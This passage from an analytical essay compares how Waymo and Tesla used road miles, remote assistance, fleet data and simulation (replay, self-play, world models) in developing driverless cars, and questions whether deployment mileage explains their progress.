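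The model has three components. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to identify the objects around the car. A slower one, trained using Google's Gemini, is a vision-language model, which connects images with concepts expressed in words. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. The full model is too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce its behaviour.

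Some rivals use a pure end-to-end system, a single network trained to turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo's components also learn together, but they pass along explicit descriptions of objects and lanes as well as the network's internal codes. A separate safety layer can then check each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety standard at Waymo's scale. Axios pointed out that Waymo benefits if regulators adopt the same standard, because newer competitors would have more to prove.

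The slower component may weaken the case that driving ability depends on road miles, because it draws on Gemini's general knowledge, which did not come from Waymo's fleet. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Its cars have rarely, if ever, encountered one, but Gemini's knowledge can help the software recognise the danger and choose another route. Waymo doesn't report how often the component improves a decision, so its importance is hard to judge.

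The timing also limits how much of Waymo's progress the new design can explain. Waymo had driven 22 million driverless miles by June 2024, months before Anguelov described the foundation model as still to be built. Parts of the new design may already have been in use, but the older one was evidently good enough to start a driverless service and begin expanding it quickly.

### What Waymo uses its road data for

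Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of its staff driving by hand. It says its driverless mileage now far exceeds the manual data, and that mistakes in driverless operation have become a major source of training examples. When the Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative and trains the software on it.

Waymo also fine-tunes the vision-language component on its own driving recordings and uses the fleet's observations to help keep its maps current. Dolgov said a system that already works well provides training data for its successor and a baseline to compare it with. Miles driven with software Waymo has since abandoned can therefore still contribute to the current version.

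Waymo goes further, saying there is "no substitute" for driverless miles. In its view, software matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because human supervisors and simulators can make unusual situations easier without anyone noticing. This is plausible, since when a supervisor takes over early, the recordings don't show the mistakes the software would have made next.

But Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix after about 65,000 driverless miles, so supervised miles, simulation and test tracks were an adequate substitute for driverless miles at that stage. The claim could still be true of the later progress from a small suburban service to one in many cities. To test it, Waymo would have to train the software with and without the driverless recordings, then compare how the two versions drive. Waymo describes no such experiment. It also has a reason to stress the value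 of driverless miles, because having so many is its main advantage over rivals.

### Help from remote staff

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a driverless car may still get human help from a distance. When the software can't confidently interpret something, it sends a question to a remote agent, who can see live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. At a construction site, for example, the question might be which lane a row of cones closes. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or suggest a path. In one example, a car on a narrow blocked street made room for a truck by using a private driveway, which it normally wouldn't enter.

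The agent advises the software but doesn't steer. The software keeps driving while it waits, often resolves the problem before an answer arrives, and can reject the advice. If the car cannot continue, Waymo may send someone to collect it. A specialist team in the United States handles crashes and other emergencies, and only its members can move a stopped vehicle remotely, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

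Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of labour a week, which is less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides, even if the agents are never idle. That is too little time for remote staff to be secretly driving the cars. It is enough to answer several short questions per ride, however, so these figures don't show how often the cars need help.

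Waymo has not said how often its cars request remote help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies in 2026, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo says that its cars need less help as the software improves, and a falling rate of requests would be some of the best available evidence of growing ability. Without that rate, we can't tell how much of the difficult driving the software does unaided.

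Remote help can also introduce mistakes. Federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Waymo had assured the senator that the software can reject suggestions, but the software did not do so in this case.

Many cars may also need help at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cause a similar rush of requests and damage roads and phone networks.

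### From Phoenix to the cities of 2026

Waymo's timetable suggests that driving ability isn't tied to particular streets, because Tampa took much less time than Phoenix. Waymo began testing in Arizona in 2016, according to In Business Phoenix's *Waymo Enters New Phase of Fully Self-Driving Testing* (2017), and needed more than four years to open a driverless service to the Phoenix public. In Tampa, it had announced its plans by November 2025, according to a post linked in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), and carried its first public riders about nine months later.

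In a new city, Waymo usually starts with supervised driving, moves on to driverless cars that carry only employees, then invites people from a waiting list and finally opens the service to everyone. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first public rides in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which all began on the same day in February 2026. Later dates come from Waymo's news posts and its 14 October announcement.

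| City | Driverless tests begin | First public riders without a driver | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | November 2017 | Summer 2019 | October 2020 |
| Dallas | Around the end of 2025 | February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| Houston | Around the end of 2025 | February 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
| San Antonio | Around the end of 2025 | February 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| San Diego and Tampa | After 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |

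The time between the first driverless tests and the first public riders fell from about 20 months in Phoenix to about three months in the Texas cities and less than two in San Diego and Tampa. Smaller service areas don't explain the drop. Phoenix's public service began in about 50 square miles of suburbs, half the area where Waymo had previously offered rides with and without safety drivers, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020). San Diego and Tampa also started with about 50 square miles each, though with only dozens of cars, while Phoenix had more than 300.

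Expansion within a city has become faster too. In May 2023 Phoenix had what Waymo calls the largest driverless ride-hailing area in the world, at 180 square miles. In late October 2026 Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets in about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). San Diego's area grew north to La Jolla two weeks after the service there opened to everyone.

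According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company uses the same software in every city. In each one, it compares the software's driving with an established baseline and looks for local peculiarities that need further training. Waymo says it finds fewer of these in each new city. Crash data offer some support for the idea that the software's driving ability carries over. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars in Atlanta had 0.81 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, not far from the 0.67 across all five areas in the analysis, even though they had driven less than a tenth as far there as in Phoenix.

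This is good evidence that most of the driving ability is general, so the software needs relatively few miles in each new city. The earlier miles may still have been necessary. The software may drive well in Tampa because it learned from Phoenix and San Francisco, or because its design improved, and both happened over the same years.

Some of the time saved comes from Waymo's operations rather than from driving ability. Waymo now has experienced staff, standard depot procedures, and partners it has trained to manage fleets, and it can prepare several cities at once. Opening dates also depend on permits and the supply of cars. In California, Waymo has to file a revised safety plan before making major changes to its service.

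We hear most about the cities that opened quickly. In July 2026, Waymo said driverless tests would soon begin in Las Vegas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, but Las Vegas was not among the 14 cities with public service that September. New Orleans and Minneapolis, which Waymo had announced together with Tampa, were not among them either. In Toronto, Waymo started preparations in 2026 and hopes to carry its first riders in 2028, according to CleanTechnica. Snow, local law and the company's priorities could each explain a slower schedule.

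Waymo also starts with an easier version of the task in new cities. Riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area could already take freeway trips in 2025, but Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone without them. A fast launch shows that the software can handle a chosen set of streets in a new place, which is less than a local driver can do.

Calendar time is therefore a rough measure of how much the software still has to learn in each city. Better measures would be the number of supervised miles Waymo drives in a city before removing the test drivers and the number of faults it finds there. *Safe, Routine, Ready* gives neither figure, so the claim that local problems are becoming rarer is based mainly on Waymo's own statements and the speed of its launches.

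## What did Tesla gain from billions of supervised miles?

Waymo paid trained staff to supervise its software in a few chosen places, while Tesla sold its software, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, to car owners and let them supervise it on almost any road. By May 2026 these owners had driven about 10 billion supervised miles, hundreds of times as many as Waymo had driven when it first carried customers with nobody supervising from inside the car. Tesla first did this in January 2026, about six and a half years after Waymo.

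### Customers' cars as a source of data

Tesla had delivered more than 10 million cars by the autumn of 2026 and had 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the company's third-quarter results. The total distance driven with FSD rose from just over 7 billion miles in early January, the figure in Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*, to 10 billion in early May, or about 25 million miles a day. If a test driver covers 200 miles in a shift, a company relying on staff would need 125,000 shifts a day to match that. Tesla doesn't pay its customers for this driving, and many of them pay Tesla a subscription to use FSD.

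Tesla could put data-collecting equipment in every car only because the equipment was cheap. Its customers' cars have no lidar, and in 2021 the company began removing radar too, so the software had to rely on cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long argued that because people drive using their eyes, good enough software should be able to drive using cameras.

The fleet can provide useful data even when a person is driving. In what Tesla calls shadow mode, new software runs on the car's computer and receives the camera images but can't steer or brake. The car compares what the software would have done, or what it expected to happen, with what actually happened. At Tesla's Autonomy Day in 2019, Karpathy explained the method using the example of vehicles that cut in from the next lane. Engineers collected clips from the fleet in which a vehicle had moved in front of a Tesla. Nobody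 had to label these by hand, because the end of each clip showed what the vehicle had done. A network trained on the clips then ran in shadow mode, and the cars sent back cases in which it had missed a cut-in or predicted one that didn't happen. Engineers added those cases to the training data and repeated the cycle before letting the network influence the driving.

Shadow mode is safe because the software's choices don't affect the car, but this is also its main weakness. As in an open-loop test, the car goes where the human steers it, so the software never has to recover from its own mistakes.

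Tesla's cars upload only a small part of what they record, selected by triggers, which are rules that fire when something interesting happens. In a 2021 conference talk, Karpathy said Tesla had written 221 triggers while teaching its cars to judge distance and speed without radar. Some fired when the camera and radar readings differed, and others when the software repeatedly lost track of a vehicle and detected it again. For this task, Tesla used its enormous fleet to find a small amount of useful video. After seven rounds of shadow mode and retraining, the team had collected a million clips of about ten seconds each, or roughly 2,800 hours. At 30 miles an hour, that is a little over 80,000 miles of driving, a distance Tesla's customers covered with FSD about every five minutes in the spring of 2026.

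With version 12 of FSD, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced most of its hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network trained on video of human drivers. Learning the whole driving task this way takes much more video than learning only to judge distance. Tesla doesn't report how much of its customers' driving ends up in the training data. Miles driven on earlier versions mostly tested software that the company has since abandoned, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) plots them separately from the miles on version 12 and later.

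The 10 billion supervised miles are a poor measure of Tesla's training data. Tesla's cars never uploaded video of most of those miles. The total also leaves out all the driving that owners did by hand, which can give the network good examples to copy.

FSD miles add evidence of the software's own mistakes, at least up to the moment when the customer takes over. The size of the fleet matters most here. At 25 million miles a day, customers encounter a situation that occurs once in a billion miles about every 40 days, compared with about every five years for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. Tesla notices the situation only if a trigger fires or a customer intervenes. Customers also take over for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as impatience or a missed turn, so engineers have to separate out the serious cases.

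### The 10-billion-mile threshold

In January 2026, after Tesla missed its target of releasing unsupervised FSD by the end of 2025, Musk wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data. He attributed this to the long tail of rare situations but gave no calculation. The fleet passed 10 billion miles in May (Hawkins, 2026, *Tesla hits Musk's threshold for 'safe unsupervised' driving*). Owners still had to supervise their cars the next day and in October.

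Musk's earlier figure of 6 billion miles comes from Tesla's 2016 master plan, where it was a guess at how much driving regulators around the world would want to see before approving the technology. His 2026 figure was about how much driving the software needed to learn from. The two needn't match, so it is a little unfair of Electrek to describe the new figure as a moved goalpost.

A better objection is that reliability improves gradually, so nothing special should happen at 10 billion miles. In a simple model where the failure rate is inversely proportional to the miles driven, going from 7 billion to 10 billion miles cuts the failure rate by 30%. That is useful, but it would make supervision unnecessary only if the software was already very close to good enough.

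The total also mixes easy and difficult driving, and motorway miles do little to prepare a robotaxi for pedestrians and junctions. But Tesla probably wasn't short of city driving. Even if only a tenth of the 10 billion miles were on city streets, that would be more than three times the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had recorded by the end of June 2026.

### Ten years of missed dates

Tesla has been predicting driverless cars since 2016. It launched FSD late that year with a staged video that it has since taken down, and claimed that the technology already worked and only needed validation, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla also missed more recent targets with shorter deadlines. Musk promised that the robotaxi network would reach half the US population by the end of 2025 (The Standard), and Tesla set more modest targets that October (VectorShift).

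| Date of prediction | What Musk or Tesla predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | FSD needs only validation | First driverless rides for customers in January 2026 |
| 2019 | 1 million robotaxis by 2020 | No robotaxi service until June 2025 |
| July 2025 | Service for half the US population by the end of 2025 | Service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| October 2025 | Eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | Still two |
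| April 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars in late 2026 | Tesla put it off to the second quarter of 2027 |

Missed dates are evidence about the forecasters as well as the technology. Musk had commercial reasons to be optimistic, since Tesla was selling FSD on the promise of what it would become. But Tesla's engineers also had the largest collection of driving data in the industry, and it evidently didn't help the company predict how much work remained.

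The robotaxi service began in Austin on 22 June 2025 with a Tesla employee in each car to monitor the software. A month later the fleet had 10 cars and had driven no driverless miles, while Waymo had just passed 100 million (Fortune, 2025). Tesla started carrying a few customers without a monitor in January 2026. In May, Hawkins counted 22 driverless cars in Austin, six in Houston and five in Dallas. By early June, Tesla offered driverless rides throughout its Austin service area (Miami Herald, *Tesla Robotaxi takes a big step toward Elon Musk's ultimate vision*), but *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin* (Miller, 2026) put the active driverless fleet there at only 13 to 20 cars. Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July.

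On an earnings call later that month, Tesla said that its robotaxis had carried paying customers 2.5 million miles, of which 380,000, or about 15%, were without a monitor in the car. The driverless total passed 1 million miles in early September. Around the same time, Tesla opened rides in the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel, to the Austin public (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4*). In October, Tesla reported nearly 2 million driverless miles, a total that 苏 dates to the end of September.

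Tesla's driverless cars also drive in fairly easy conditions. In October the service covered only small parts of its cities, kept to low-speed routes, and largely avoided highways and the more difficult districts (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). In the Bay Area it still used safety drivers.

Lambert also reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said on the October earnings call that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. At first, owners will be able to add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, so the cars will drive themselves only where that fleet already operates. Tesla has also said that some customers may receive a Cybercab by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they won't be able to use it.

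This plan is a considerable retreat from Tesla's original strategy. The company had expected data from everywhere to produce software that could drive anywhere, and expected an update to then make millions of cars driverless at once. Instead, it is opening one small area at a time, as Waymo did.

### The two companies compared

Waymo and Tesla worked on much the same problem with very different amounts of driving, so comparing them is a natural experiment, meaning one that no researcher designed.

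| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| First customers ride without a supervisor in the car | Summer 2019 | January 2026 |
| Miles the software had driven on public roads by then | More than 10 million | More than 7 billion |
| Time from those rides to 1 million driverless miles | About three and a half years | About seven months |
| Latest total of driverless miles | 271 million (June 2026) | Nearly 2 million (September 2026) |

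The amount of supervised driving was not the main thing holding developers back, at least for a company that already had about 10 million miles. If it had been, Tesla should have been able to remove its supervisors first, because it had hundreds of times as many miles as Waymo and by 2026 could use much better learning methods than Waymo had in 2019.

Tesla's experience is a problem for the simplest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. By having its customers supervise the cars, Tesla largely avoided the limit that safety puts on gathering data from deployment. Its customers drove billions of supervised miles, yet Waymo reached driverless operation first with a tiny fraction of the driving.

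Waymo itself holds a more careful version of the argument, which is that supervised miles can't replace driverless ones. That may well be right about the later stages, but when Waymo opened in Phoenix it had driven too few driverless miles for them to explain why it was first.

The comparison is also weak evidence about much lower mileage. Waymo drove more than 10 million miles before it carried customers without a supervisor, and it might have failed with 100,000. Extra miles could be extremely useful to a company that has driven very few, even if they add almost nothing once it has driven billions.

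### What else differed

Tesla's own fleet provides some of the best evidence that something other than miles was limiting the company's progress. Tesla has acknowledged that cars with its third-generation computer, Hardware 3, cannot support unsupervised driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that owners who had paid for that ability asked in October when they would learn about a free upgrade, and Tesla skipped the question. Tesla has instead given these cars a reduced version of FSD, which imitates the full version much as Waymo's student models imitate its foundation model.

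Tesla's engineers can use the same fleet data for both generations of computer, but the company expects only the newer cars to become driverless. More miles won't change that if the older computer can't run a good enough network. The older cars also have lower-resolution cameras, at about 1.2 megapixels compared with about 5 on the newer ones. Whether the computer or the cameras hold the older cars back, the limit is in the hardware. For years, Tesla collected data faster than its cars' computers could use what might be learned from it.

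This fits Naumann and colleagues' finding that a larger network needed less data. A carmaker has to choose a computer it can afford to put in every car, then keep it for a decade or replace it at great expense. Waymo owns its cars, has far fewer of them, and can spend more on each.

Sensors are the most obvious difference between the two companies. Without lidar, a Tesla has to judge distance from images. It usually does this well, but a driverless car has to cope with the rare occasions when low sun, dirt on the lens or an unfamiliar shape makes an image hard to interpret. More training can help a network make better use of an image, but it can't restore detail that the camera never captured.

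Musk's threshold might be right for cars that rely on cameras. Perhaps a system with lidar and maps can go driverless after 10 million miles, while one without them needs billions. In that case, the amount of driving would have been the limit for Tesla, though not for Waymo. Comparing the two companies can't rule this out, because no company has tried Waymo's approach without lidar or Tesla's approach with it. If this is true, better sensors can replace billions of miles of driving, and the number of miles a company needs depends partly on how it designs its cars.

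Tesla and Waymo also differ in their use of maps, though less than they used to. Musk argued for years that systems which depend on maps are brittle. But in October 2026, after a shareholder complained that FSD had trouble with speed limits, parking and choosing routes, Elluswamy said that Tesla was building its own maps from what the fleet learns (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*). A real difference remains between the two companies, although Lambert thinks otherwise. Waymo's maps give the software the exact layout of the road before the car arrives, while Tesla's plans are mostly about navigation and parking, and misjudging where to park is less dangerous than misjudging a lane. Still, Tesla's change of plan suggests that billions of miles of driving had not taught the network to do without stored knowledge of particular places.

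Tesla's supporters can reasonably point out that its software has to drive in a much wider range of places than Waymo's. Customers use FSD on motorways, in small towns and on country roads across the United States, and in nine European Union countries. Waymo's software needs to work only in cities that the company has chosen and mapped. Software that has to drive everywhere may need far more data than software that has to drive in Phoenix, and a small network may drive less well on each kind of road because its capacity is spread over so many.

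Tesla's aim of making FSD drive everywhere doesn't fully explain the delay, because the company could have removed the supervisor in a few easy suburbs in 2020, as Waymo did. Its present service runs in areas like these. Either Tesla's software wasn't reliable enough even for those streets until 2026, or the company wasn't trying very hard to build a local service. The second possibility is plausible because Tesla was already making money from supervised FSD, while Waymo had no comparable product to sell.

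Tolerance of risk is harder to compare. Tesla accepted more risk than Waymo in one respect, by letting ordinary drivers supervise unfinished software. It also had a strong reason to keep requiring supervision. Hawkins notes that Waymo accepts liability when its cars cause a crash, whereas Tesla's terms place responsibility on the owner because FSD is officially a driver assistance system. Tesla would find it much harder to blame the person in the car once that person was no longer supervising. It might therefore have waited longer to remove the supervisor than Waymo would have with equally good software.

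Tesla may also have removed its monitors at a lower level of reliability than Waymo required, in which case its software was even further behind than the dates suggest. The two companies don't publish comparable figures on how often their software would have failed without a supervisor, so we can't tell which company required more reliability. Tesla's driverless fleet was also too small in 2026 for its crash record to answer the question.

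With only two companies and at least six important differences, nobody can work out how much each difference contributed. Tesla could learn much more on its own by training the same network on data from 1 billion, 3 billion and 10 billion miles of driving, running each version on the same computer, and measuring how often customers had to intervene. If the results barely differed, the last 7 billion miles added little. Tesla may have done something like this internally, but it hasn't published the results. The closest public studies used NVIDIA and Li Auto data, and in them closed-loop gains slowed or stopped.

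### Could the miles still pay off?

So far, the comparison has been about who went driverless first. Tesla also intended its strategy to make expansion fast and cheap once the software was ready, and it may do better on that measure.

Tesla's driverless mileage grew quickly in the second half of 2026. The total rose from 1 million miles in early September to nearly 2 million at the end of the month, or about 250,000 miles a week. Waymo averaged 280,000 a week between February 2023 and June 2024, so by this measure Tesla was two or three years behind. According to 苏, Tesla's total was growing by more than 10% a week. If weekly mileage kept growing by 10% a week, it would reach Waymo's 4 million a week in about seven months.

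That projection is more of an illustration than a forecast. At Waymo's mileage per car, about 200 vehicles would drive 250,000 miles a week. Adding 10% to a fleet of 200 takes only 20 cars, but adding 10% to a fleet of 4,000 takes 400 cars every week, along with the depots, cleaners and remote staff to support them. Waymo's mileage grew fast in 2024 but levelled off in the first half of 2026. Tesla's executives have also claimed exponential growth before it happened. Smart Cities Dive quotes Elluswamy describing robotaxi growth as "literally exponential" in July, when the driverless total was 380,000 miles.

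Tesla does have an advantage in manufacturing. Its Texas factory has equipment to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year. At that rate, it could match Waymo's September fleet in about 12 days, although Tesla warns that installed capacity is not the same as actual production. A car without lidar costs less to build, and Goldman Sachs estimated Tesla's cost advantage at 5 to 30 cents a mile, according to SentiSense's *Tesla Cybercab logs 1 million unsupervised miles, draws NHTSA audit*. A difference of 5 cents a mile would matter little to a customer choosing between two rides, but 30 cents would save $1.50 on a five-mile trip, which could be enough to win customers.

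The breadth of FSD's experience could prove even more valuable. Tesla expanded its driverless rides from one city to six in about six months, and customers had already supervised its software in all of them. Waymo has to bring cars, test drivers and maps to a new city before it learns much about the streets there, whereas Tesla starts with years of recordings from local owners, which it can search for the junctions where people take over most often. If this works as well as Tesla hopes, the supervised miles will have saved a lot of time in expanding the service, but not in making it driverless.

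The evidence that supervised miles prepared Tesla's software for driverless service is still thin. Tesla's six cities are all in Texas and Florida, with warm weather and wide roads, and its cars cover only small parts of them. Waymo also opened in several cities within a few months in 2026, with far less supervised driving in each. A more revealing test would be for Tesla to remove the monitors from its cars on highways and in crowded city centres, where its customers have already driven huge distances. If driverless service spread there within months, with few new faults, that would be good evidence that the supervised miles had helped, but they would look much less useful if Tesla had to work through each new kind of road slowly.

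## Could simulation have replaced the miles?

Waymo and Tesla cars drove millions of miles on real roads before carrying customers without a supervisor. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a simulator could not easily have replaced those miles. If it could have, safety would not have had to limit how much practice the software got.

A traffic simulator has to reproduce what the car's sensors detect, how other road users behave, and which situations come up. Developers can replay recorded drives, have simulated drivers practise with each other, or use a learned model to generate the sensor data. Each method needs different information from real roads.

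### Replaying recorded drives

The simplest kind of simulation starts from a recording. Engineers rebuild the scene, put new software in control of the car and see whether it drives better than the old version. They can also alter the scene, as Luo and colleagues did when they added a pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle. The streets, traffic and sensor data all come from real roads.

Problems begin when the software does something the original driver did not. In a plain replay, the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths whatever happens, so if the software brakes earlier than the human did, the vehicle behind may hit the simulated car. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, had to count such collisions separately from those the software caused. According to Waymo (2026), methods that rebuild a scene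 purely from recorded images also break down when the simulated car takes a very different route, because no camera recorded the view from there.

One remedy is to keep the recorded starting point but let the traffic react. *DriveZero* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, took this approach. It used 922,703 scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded human driving, to train a network by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths in half of the simulated scenes, and in the rest they followed a formula that keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead. In about 21 hours of training on 96 graphics processors (GPUs), the software drove for the equivalent of roughly 330 years.

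Replay can stretch a small amount of road data a long way, and the recordings can come from ordinary cars with human drivers.

### Self-play among simulated drivers

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, describes a network that learned to drive without any recorded driving. Like AlphaZero, it learned from copies of itself. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, and one network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. The worlds used eight artificial street maps with 136 kilometres of road in total. The researchers stretched, skewed and mirrored these maps to make 128 versions.

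Driving has no winner, so the researchers had to write a reward with nine terms. The network earned points for reaching places along its route, keeping to its lane and making progress. It lost points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, reversing and accelerating harshly, and it lost a small amount for every moment spent moving.

The researchers randomly varied the weights on many of these terms between simulated drivers. Some drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Each driver received its own weights but not anyone else's, so the network had to learn to cope with drivers whose habits it couldn't know in advance. The researchers also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles, and made up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

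The simulated road users travelled 1.6 billion kilometres, or about a billion miles, more than three times Waymo's driverless total through June 2026. The run took less than ten days on a single computer with eight GPUs and cost less than $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometres. In one hour, the computer simulated about 4.5 million miles, roughly what Waymo's fleet was driving each week in 2026.

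Most of this driving was uneventful, as it is on real roads. The researchers discarded about 80% of it during training because the network had already predicted how it would turn out. Uneventful miles cost almost nothing in simulation, whereas a company with a real fleet has to pay for the cars and staff to drive them. Some skills still took a great deal of practice. The drivers needed about 90 million kilometres before they could reliably merge past an obstruction that blocked several lanes. That is several times the distance Waymo's software had driven on public roads before its first driverless rides for customers.

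The researchers then tested the finished network on three public benchmarks: CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with artificial towns; nuPlan, which uses scenes from the recordings that Xiaomi used; and Waymax, Waymo's simulator for its own published recordings. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Other vehicles | Best earlier system | Apple's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes | Follow programmed rules, with staged hazards | 90 | 93 |
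| nuPlan | Start in recorded positions, then follow a formula | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Follow recorded paths, with a formula controlling their speed | At most 94.3 | 99.2 |

One network beat systems designed or trained for each benchmark. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, all of which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed to flaws in the test or to other road users. They judged only five of its 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes to be both avoidable and the network's fault.

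The tests were easier than they sound, however. A car-following formula controlled most of the traffic in the nuPlan and Waymax tests, although the paper describes the network as driving "amidst recorded human drivers". Vehicles controlled this way do not hesitate, wave someone through or change their minds as human drivers do. The scenes in both tests also lasted only 8 to 14 seconds. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on the same nuPlan test with a thousandth of the simulated experience, so either most of Apple's billion miles were unnecessary or the test is too easy to show what they added.

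The simulated drivers averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, meaning a collision or a car leaving the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers. But every other driver in this test was a copy of the same network, with its weights set for safety. The researchers also removed the random variations in how the cars responded to the controls, used ordinary traffic lights and made vehicles seem slightly larger than they were. The result shows that the network rarely crashes among copies of itself under these conditions, but not how often it would crash among human drivers.

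The experiment's main limit is that the network never had to interpret sensor data. The simulator gave it the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, along with an accurate map. A real car has to infer most of this from cameras, radar and lidar. The nuPlan and Waymax tests included some errors from real sensing, such as wrong traffic light states and obstacles that appeared late, and the network still performed well. But Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they can't make claims about the physical world until someone transfers such a network to a real car.

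Self-play relies less on real roads than any other kind of simulation. Apple trained its system without human driving data, but needed recordings to test whether the system drove well. Its researchers also built a lot of their own knowledge of driving into the nine rewards used to train it.

### Generating what the sensors would record

A world model is a learned simulator that generates what a car's sensors would record next, given the car's actions. It can therefore supply the images that self-play usually leaves out. Waymo announced its own in February 2026. The company adapted Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind had trained on a very large collection of videos, to produce matching camera and lidar data.

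Engineers can control the Waymo World Model in three ways. They can have the simulated car act differently than it did in a recorded drive, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can move other road users or change the road layout. They can also ask in words for a change such as snow or nightfall, or for a completely new scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

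Genie 3 was trained on videos from far beyond Waymo's fleet, so simulating with it is different from replaying the fleet's recorded drives. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional simulators are limited by the road data a company collects, while the new one can simulate situations Waymo's fleet never observed. Waymo can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its own sensors would have recorded. It still needs real-world data, but much of that can come from other people's cameras. Only the lidar data has to match Waymo's own equipment, and test cars with human drivers could record that.

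Like the general knowledge that Waymo's driving software takes from Gemini, this weakens the argument that driving ability depends on deployment.

How much simulation weakens the argument depends on its accuracy, and Waymo publishes no measurements of that. A generated elephant can look convincing and still walk in front of the car in a way no elephant would. Software trained on such a scene might learn the wrong response, and engineers who tested it in the same simulator wouldn't notice. Waymo says quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations, though a more efficient version of the model has helped.

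### The gap between simulation and reality

Software that drives well in simulation often drives worse elsewhere, for several reasons. The most obvious is sensing. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) points out that self-play alone does not produce software usable in a car, because the network learns from a tidy description of the scene instead of raw sensor data.

A common solution is to train two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher learns to drive with perfect information. The student receives camera images and learns to choose the same path as the teacher. The difference between their scores roughly measures what is lost when software has to work from images. Xiaomi's teacher scored 95.8 on a test of four-second plans, and its student scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers in the recordings. On a harder test the teacher scored 55.6 and the student 51.5.

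Those differences look small, but planning four seconds ahead is much easier than driving a whole route. Xiaomi trained another version of the student with extra simulated scenes, and it scored 95.3 on the first test, slightly better than the human drivers. But when this version drove by itself through photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, it completed only 54.5% of the average route, which was still better than the other systems in the comparison. Some of the failures may come from faults in the reconstructed images, but a system can evidently beat humans on a short test and still be far from driving reliably.

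*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) used simple images instead of realistic ones. The simulator drew vehicles as boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. The researchers trained a student on these pictures, then retrained only the part that interprets images, using pairs of real and simulated views of the same scene. The student kept what it had learned about driving, but the retraining still required real images. Drawing even these crude pictures slowed the simulation to about 50,000 steps a second on one GPU, while simulators without images can run hundreds of thousands.

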